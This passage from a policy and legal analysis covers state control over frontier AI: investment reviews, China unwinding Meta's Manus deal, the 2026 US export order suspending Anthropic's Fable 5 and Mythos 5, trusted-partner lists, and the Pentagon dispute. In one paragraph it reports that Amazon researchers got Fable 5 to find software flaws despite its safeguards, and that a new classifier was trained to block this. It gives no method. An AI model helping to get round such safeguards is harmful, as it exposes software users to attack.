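A week later OpenAI, G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster on that campus. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. OpenAI said it had developed the plan in close coordination with the US government. The plan committed the UAE to invest in American AI infrastructure. The two governments had settled the outline before the companies announced the project, whereas a company normally signs a deal and then asks for approval.

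Despite political support, American officials did not issue the first licences for Nvidia chips under the wider arrangement until October 2025. According to press reports at the time, these licences covered sites run by American companies but not G42, and officials had waited for firm Emirati plans to invest in the United States before issuing them. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

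That was a small fraction of what a gigawatt of computing would need. The project was under construction at the time of the November approval, and its first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026. Further expansion will depend on more chip deliveries, so the government can reopen the terms even though it never had a formal veto over the partnership as a whole.

The reported wait for Emirati investment also shows that approval can come with conditions that have little to do with diversion or espionage. The two governments negotiated the arrangement outside the CFIUS statute, which limits the conditions officials can impose, so American officials were freer to combine security with trade and investment.

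### A licence can be enough in Britain

CFIUS generally cannot review a deal that only licenses technology or sells model access to a foreign customer. When drafting the 2018 law, Congress considered covering technology that American companies contributed to joint ventures abroad, but left this to export controls.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, is broader. It applies to domestic as well as foreign buyers, and covers the acquisition of companies and of "qualifying assets", which include ideas, information and techniques with economic value. The Act's examples include source code, algorithms and software. A person can acquire control of an asset by gaining the right to use it, or to use it more than before.

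The University of Manchester had agreed to license a vision sensor to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The sensor processes images on the chip that captures them, which makes it useful for fast-moving robots and drones. The licence would have let the company use the university's intellectual property to develop, make and sell products. The university was not selling shares, a business or the underlying patents.

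On 20 July 2022 the Business Secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, issued a final order blocking the licence. It was the first time a minister had blocked a deal under the Act. The brief reason given in the published notice was that the technology had both civilian and military uses, and could help build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten British security. A company can ask a court to review such an order, but normally only within 28 days.

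The British government could also call in a deal for review if a British developer licensed its model weights or training code to a foreign partner. The developer would not usually have to notify the government first, because compulsory notification covers certain acquisitions of companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, but not acquisitions of assets such as weights or code. The parties can notify the government voluntarily if they want certainty. Ministers have said they expect to call in asset deals only rarely.

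A developer also cannot rely on a non-exclusive licence to avoid security objections. Freshfields considers such licences less risky under merger law because others can still obtain the same input. But a security reviewer may care only whether the wrong company can use the technology, regardless of how many other licensees there are.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

China has gone further by undoing Meta's completed purchase of Manus, a company based in Singapore. Manus makes AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It built them largely on other companies' models, so it was not a frontier developer itself. Its founders began the work in China, then moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore in mid-2025. Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta, and the press reported a price of $2 billion or more.

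The companies completed the deal that month, so official scrutiny came too late to affect the signing. On 8 January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it would assess the purchase under rules on export control, technology transfer, outbound investment, data and cross-border mergers. In March, two Manus executives were reported to be unable to leave China. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* says the authorities barred them, but according to Chambers, the original report described guidance, not a formal exit ban. The ministry said in April that it was unaware of the matter.

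On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, announced that its office for reviewing foreign investment had prohibited the foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The one-sentence announcement gave no reasons and, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted, did not name Meta.

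The office acted under security-review measures that took effect in 2021. The measures cover "direct and indirect" foreign investment and require investors to file before taking control of a business in fields such as key technologies and important internet services. The review has three stages. Officials can clear a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and they can order the parties to reverse a deal they have already completed. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), the Manus acquisition was the first completed deal that Chinese authorities had ordered unwound under the measures.

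Other laws available to officials were less suited to reversing the deal. O'Melveny points out that controls on technology exports and data transfers do not let regulators reverse a change of ownership. Chinese merger law might have allowed it, but the regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and had to publish its reasoning. The Commerce Ministry's January list therefore does not reliably show which law officials relied on. It named possible lines of inquiry, and no authority has publicly found that Manus or Meta broke the rules it covered.

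The jurisdictional argument is harder, since an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The decision referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project", not to shares in a particular company. Chambers infers that officials treated the technology, the staff and the early work in Beijing as one continuous Chinese undertaking that Meta had indirectly acquired. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, similarly argues that Chinese regulators consider where a company's technology, people and data come from as well as where it is registered. Both accounts are reconstructions, because the office has not explained how strong the connection with China must be. A start-up that leaves China after six months of work therefore cannot know whether it has left early enough.

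Meta and Manus could not appeal, because Chinese law makes a security-review decision final, with no administrative or court review. Chambers argues that companies can normally explain themselves or propose changes before officials make a final decision, and suspects that talks with the parties had failed. The measures provide for such talks, but the published decision does not show whether any took place. In an American case, Ralls would at least have entitled Meta to see the unclassified evidence.

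Separating the companies took months. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Meta had cut Manus off from its data and that Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. In August, Manus told users it would delete some of the data they had generated since 29 December (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). Manus announced on 1 September that it was operating independently again under its founders.

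Manus's ownership was less clear by then. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) described talks that might make the Chinese technology company Tencent its largest shareholder. Although shares can change hands again, Meta's engineers will still know what they learned in four months of working with Manus.

### Approval for foreign money in Chinese AI firms

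Three days before the Manus decision, Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported that Chinese agencies had told several private technology firms, including the developer Moonshot AI, to refuse American capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. Reuters, relaying the report, also named the developer StepFun. It corrected an earlier account of ByteDance, clarifying that regulators had decided on similar restrictions for the company but that the report did not say they had told ByteDance about them.

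If the report is right, these firms need government consent before accepting even small investments that give investors far less control than normally triggers a Chinese security review. But the evidence is thin, because the account rests on unnamed sources and no Chinese official had confirmed it, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*. Private guidance also gives firms no published standard or deadline for an answer. Separately, a US Treasury rule has limited some American investments in Chinese AI since January 2025.

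China's published rules have so far dealt with money and technology leaving the country. Singh's *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows* describes new rules that widen approval and reporting duties for Chinese investment abroad. They would affect a founder who wanted to repeat Manus's move to Singapore, but they do not require a Chinese lab to get approval before accepting foreign money. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Under that draft, deploying a covered model overseas would count as a technology export even if no foreigner bought a share in the company.

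## Export licences as a veto over who may use a model

The American government had already claimed a similar power by the time China published its draft. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter, under export law, requiring a licence before any foreigner could use two of the company's models. For 18 days, the Commerce Department could veto access to them.

### How one letter can impose a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the law through the Export Administration Regulations. A company normally looks up its product on a published list, checks the destination and the customer, and applies for a licence if the rules require one. Wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years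 in prison, according to a Justice Department court filing.

BIS can bypass the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published proposal or comment period. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters dealt with specific customers and often preceded public rules.

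Under the deemed export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A chip design company in California may therefore need a licence before it shows certain plans to a Chinese engineer on a work visa. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

### The order of 12 June

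Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations doing defensive security work. American and British officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

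Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, recounts press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials, who were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

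Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company, until further notice, to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic failed to comply.

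Lutnick cited two powers. Section 4817 of the export law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters reported that officials feared this kind of diversion, while Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be true if he named the type of risk but not the facts behind it. Anthropic also said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

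The order allowed no time to prepare, and the two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had an informal warning. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said officials had asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that it had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such request and says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

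The order still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough.

### Partial clearance and withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, and its co-founder Tom Brown later joined talks with Lutnick. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Lutnick relaxed them in his second letter, on 26 June, and the Commerce Department withdrew them on 30 June.

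| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic supplies it to selected Glasswing partners | Anthropic releases it to the public |
| 12 June | Every foreign person needs a licence; Anthropic cuts off all users | Every foreign person needs a licence; Anthropic cuts off all users |
| 26 June | Organisations in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees no longer need a licence | No change |
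| 30 June | The licence requirement ends; Anthropic still supplies only a set of US organisations | The licence requirement ends; public access returns on 1 July |

The annex covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters report cited in The State of AI's *US Clears Anthropic to Bring Back Mythos 5*. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier in June. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. An organisation in the annex could therefore later lose its permission to use the model.

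According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic made the repair by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said that in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocked the technique Amazon had found. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so some customers got back a slightly less useful product.

Anthropic also disputed how serious the original problem had been. In its tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. If that is right, restricting Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from China. Sacks had described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable, and officials may have feared that it would expose more of the underlying model's abilities. Anthropic, which was assessing its own product, said the bypass had exposed no capability unique to its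 Mythos-class models.

### Customers and foreign staff

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It lost access along with everyone else. Even American companies with no foreign employees lost access, because Anthropic could not separate their staff from other users quickly enough.

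Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality. A bank that buys access for 10,000 employees, for instance, might have to know which of them are foreign nationals and keep those employees from using a colleague's account. The second letter avoided this problem for organisations in the annex by exempting their foreign staff as well.

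Anthropic's own foreign employees were among those barred on 12 June. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. The 26 June exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff applied only to Mythos 5, so for the next four days they could use that model without a licence but still needed one for the version with more safeguards.

### "Protocols and standards and releases"

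In his second letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". Axios, which published the sentence, noted that he did not elaborate. The commitment applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the letter called the "Covered Models".

"Protocols" could mean procedures for reporting a newly discovered bypass, and "standards" could mean the tests a safeguard must pass. "Releases" might refer to when a model becomes available, which customers receive it, or both. If "work with" means discussing these matters with the government and considering its views, Anthropic accepted a consultation right, but if it means reaching agreement before each release, the government gained a veto. The ordinary meaning of the words favours consultation, and an official who wanted a veto could have written that Anthropic must obtain approval.

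The distinction mattered little while the licence requirement lasted, because Anthropic needed permission to give foreigners access anyway. It mattered more once the requirement ended. The quoted sentence does not specify which agency Anthropic is to consult, when the agency must reply, how a disagreement would be resolved or when the duty ends. It is also unclear whether a later version such as Mythos 5.1 would count as a covered model, or whether giving a model to a foreign government's testers would count as a release.

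Anthropic published a fuller set of commitments on 30 June:

- **Early access.** Government partners will be able to test models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and their safeguards, before a broad release.
- **Information.** Anthropic will tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
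- **Research.** It will create teams to work on shared government priorities and set aside computing power for government testing.
- **Common standards.** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard.

These commitments give the government notice and a chance to comment, but they don't let it stop a release. Anthropic did not say who decides whether a model qualifies for early access or how long officials have to test it. Anthropic presented the commitments partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, so not all of them were new concessions. Still, The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

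On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners, although the order had ended and it no longer needed a licence to do so. In September it was doing the same for Mythos 5.1, according to a Politico report relayed in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic may have been following its own later commitments, cooperating under the voluntary June framework, or trying to avoid another order, so this does not show that Lutnick's sentence still bound the company.

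The threat of another order probably matters more than whether a court would enforce the promise, because BIS can send a new letter far faster than the government could sue over the meaning of "work with". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary framework, according to S&P Global (2026).

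### Whether using a model is an export

The first question in the legal dispute is what, if anything, Anthropic exports when a customer queries its model. The department did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority, so lawyers have had to reconstruct much of the government's case. They consider three possible exports: the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

Rozenshtein finds that export controls fit model weights most easily, because the weights are the technology itself. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But when a customer uses the model remotely, the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. A control on weights could therefore apply to Anthropic's foreign employees but not to its foreign customers.

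The government could instead argue that some answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, so instructions for building a controlled cyber tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's order applied to the models themselves, without identifying particular answers or the controlled items they would help someone build. Most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with such items. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that the safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which it and Anthropic disagreed about.

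The essay predicts that the department will cite distillation to argue that access itself counts as an export. In distillation, one lab sends another's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese labs do this. The argument has some force, because enough access can transfer some of a model's abilities without transferring its weights. But BIS said in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of laborious extraction has therefore not been enough to make something a deemed export before.

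Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to an even more direct obstacle, which is that BIS advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law. Critics say the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Legislators sometimes confirm powers that an agency already has, so BIS's own opinions are better evidence than the bill that it lacks this one.

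The order is also broader than the stated risk. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users linked to specified countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, including, for example, a Canadian paralegal or a French hospital. The government could reply that a hostile intelligence service can use a customer in a friendly country as a front. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported cyber capabilities give some factual basis for fearing diversion, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on these grounds. On the published arguments, the government's claim over model weights is plausible, but its claim over ordinary remote use is weak.

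R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects on practical grounds that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track a shipment of chips by serial number, but they cannot track software this way. The June order suggests that a hosted model does have a chokepoint, the developer's servers. That chokepoint was crude, because Anthropic could turn off the models within hours but could not quickly sort users by nationality.

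### Interagency review and the courts

At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Kessler said the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but he said BIS does not need their formal sign-off for an "is informed" letter. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it followed an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre later agreed that both the original and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

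Kessler's answer does not settle this, because Lutnick had cited two powers. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817 before treating the models as emerging technology. If the government relied only on section 744.22, it had a stronger case for skipping that process but a weaker one for covering users with no link to the specified countries. The four members also asked what would justify lifting the order and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first.

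Courts have limited power to review export-licence decisions. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or made without the required procedure. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from those provisions. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the powers Congress granted, but judges require a clear breach for the second claim, which the Supreme Court likened to a "Hail Mary pass" in 2025.

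Legion LegalTech made that claim when it sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It also argued that the model's outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions. Anthropic might also have used *Ralls*, the wind-farm case, to claim a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence.

The department withdrew its order a week after Legion sued, so the government could also argue that the case was moot. Courts ordinarily dismiss a case when there is nothing left to remedy. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), a federal appeals court dismissed an export dispute as moot after the State Department agreed to stop refusing the company's licence applications. The government made a similar argument in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a case about computer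 files for 3D-printed guns. A plaintiff can respond that the government might repeat its action, and Kessler's remark about the tools at his disposal would support that argument.

Courts have ruled on other measures against Anthropic. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a government designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court upheld another. An export order that lasts 18 days leaves courts far less time to rule. In October Anthropic proposed reversing the burden by requiring officials to ask a court to block a dangerous model, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*.

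### The November rule on remote computing

After withdrawing the June order, BIS published no general licence requirement for using AI models. Instead, BIS (2026) announced a rule about remote access to chips on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small cluster for a frontier developer.

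The rule can still affect access to models. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also requires a licence to use remote computing to train or supply models for those companies. A developer that serves Chinese-owned customers from data centres abroad may therefore need a licence, even if no one ships chips to those customers.

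WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has authority for all of this, given its earlier cloud guidance and its support for the Remote Access Security Act, which had not become law. The rule has one advantage over the June order, in that it starts with physically exported chips and puts conditions on their later use. BIS also claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these remote services, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules as retroactive.

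The November rule formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). WilmerHale notes that it also added another provision under which BIS can tell individual companies that they need a licence for specified items. BIS can therefore still impose a licence requirement on a developer by private letter.

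## Informal requests and lists of approved partners

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order offering developers a voluntary arrangement. Under it, a developer can ask officials whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one with cyber capabilities above a classified threshold. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for foreigners to use Anthropic's models.

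The government gets its 30 days with such a model before the developer releases it to trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days. An abandoned draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

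A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order, though "voluntary in form", builds a lasting structure for review, including secret benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. Because the threshold is secret, a developer that wants to know whether its model is covered has to ask. The order also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 40 days, and neither could a company that officials left off the partner list.

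An informal request can work as a veto if the company expects to be worse off refusing than complying. Early access lets officials learn of a release before the company has committed itself. An official can then ask the company to wait or to leave out a particular customer. If the company agrees, the customer has no government order to appeal, and the company can say the decision was its own. Courts generally review agency decisions that have legal consequences, and a phone call asking a company to wait is hard to classify as one.

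### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave the government a preview of its three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) before releasing them. In late June it announced that, at the government's request, only a few trusted partners would get them at first, and that it had told officials who was taking part (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said officials were approving access "customer by customer".

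These descriptions imply different rights. Sharing a list of names notifies the government, but officials may never comment on it. A government that approves each customer can veto individual sales. Neither description shows whether officials removed anyone from the list, or whether OpenAI would have gone ahead if they had.

OpenAI presented the limited release as temporary, calling it the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" while it worked with the administration on the June order's framework and a "repeatable process" for later models. Officials had until 1 August to design that framework, so they were asking OpenAI to follow a procedure that did not yet exist.

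OpenAI could also see what might happen without the government's goodwill, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline under Lutnick's export order. There is no public evidence that officials mentioned that order to OpenAI, but they would hardly have needed to for the company to understand the risk.

John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told Combs that the government's recent moves were a "power grab" over an expressive technology and lacked transparency and accountability. OpenAI did not want this kind of release to become a long-term answer to the government's concerns.

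### Trusted partners and Gold Eagle

Developers had already been choosing early users for their most dangerous models, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration was now dictating which companies and organisations could use the latest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' AI releases.

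Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the CNBC story, gives the denial at more length. The official said that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models. This is partly compatible with CNBC's report, because officials could approve a list of early users without approving the later public release. But if companies decide how widely to release a model, officials cannot also be dictating who gets it first. CNBC's report and the denial both come from unnamed people, and the order's instruction to "collaborate" on choosing partners could describe either arrangement.

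It is also unclear how far the scheme had progressed by then. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) presented the transfer of power as complete. Reporter.gr wrote more cautiously that the new mechanism could give the White House a decisive role and that Glasswing and Daybreak might come to need government approval for their partners. The July reports are stronger evidence that a practice was developing than that an approval system was already established.

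That same week the administration announced Gold Eagle, a joint programme with industry to find and deal with cyber threats. It appears to be the clearinghouse that the June order told the Treasury to set up with other agencies. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and helps distribute patches. A different part of the order covers the choice of trusted partners. The two tasks are connected in practice, because organisations with early access to a powerful model will find flaws that need fixing before attackers get similar tools.

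A company that wants to become a trusted partner has little to go on:

- **Who proposes names.** The order leaves this open. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI shared the partners' participation with officials, which suggests that the developer drew up the list.
- **Who decides.** CNBC's sources said the White House does.
- **What the criteria are.** The order gives only two purposes, promoting "secure innovation" and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need these models.

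Those purposes favour a power company over a law firm, but they don't make clear whether a foreign bank with American branches qualifies. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described widespread uncertainty about the programme and said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Companies want to be on the list partly because competitors on it can use a better model sooner.

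David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, warned that too much bureaucracy could make the United States lose its lead in AI. Reporter.gr reported his warning alongside the release of Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in independent tests, and American officials have no say over who gets it first.

### The request about British testers

The September request concerned access to new models by the British government's AI Security Institute, which had often tested models before release. According to the Politico report relayed by enikos.gr, a senior administration official said that the White House wanted to examine new models and secure American systems before the companies shared the models with America's partners. The official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security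 Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also quotes the official giving a broader reason, "Because they're American companies".

These reasons support requests of different scope and duration. If the aim is to patch American systems first, the request should end when the patches are ready. If the companies' nationality is reason enough, the government could make the same request about any foreign customer, indefinitely.

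The June order comes closest to a published basis for the request. If the British institute counts as a trusted partner, the order would let American officials see a covered model up to 30 days before the institute does. But the order is voluntary and covers only models above the secret threshold, whereas the official spoke of all new frontier models. The reported request also ran until American tests were finished, with no mention of a 30-day limit.

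Anthropic appears to have complied, since it did not give Mythos 5.1 to the institute, but the evidence that the request caused this is circumstantial. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September, before the request became public. Anthropic had also limited the previous version, Mythos 5, to American organisations when the export order ended in June. The company declined to comment on Politico's report.

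OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The reports do not date the White House's request, which may have come after the tests, so the tests do not show that OpenAI defied it. De Zoete told the committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

The Telegraph reported that the administration dropped the request, which it could do without repealing a regulation or cancelling a licence. The reversal removed one obstacle but did not oblige Anthropic to submit a model, since testing in Britain is also voluntary. The British government had made the institute's access central to its AI safety policy and to its hopes of leading work on a global agreement, but it had no legal way to challenge a request from American officials to American companies.

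### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had already faced consequences for refusing the government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, based largely on facts neither side contested.

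In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and on surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI made possible.

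Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, and to stop it from working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with his department. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

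Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47pm the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal designation Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. It kept the company out of purchases for national security systems, and the law behind it did not let Hegseth forbid defence contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. But contractors had begun reassessing their dependence on Anthropic, and in many cases looking for ways to end it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to another company's model for a project with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence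 agency. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

Anthropic estimated in litigation that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. An injunction stopped most of the measures after four weeks, but other technology firms still saw a danger to themselves. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that officials may not use national security as a pretext in a disagreement over contract terms, and that ignoring established procedures destabilises government contracting.

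Refusal did Anthropic serious harm within days, but parts of the government kept dealing with the company. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called the company hostile two days earlier, emailed Amodei about contract language and wrote that they were "very close here". By April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos.

### Two rulings on one dispute

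Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both rulings can stand because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

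| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Section 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain security law |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Pentagon's failure to follow required procedures | Unlawful | An error that made no difference |
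| Practical result | A permanent injunction against the broader measures | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts |

Lin found that Claude's restrictions had not troubled the Pentagon for two years, and that officials had raised the idea of a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. She also accepted Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. She wrote that officials were free to choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties for criticism.

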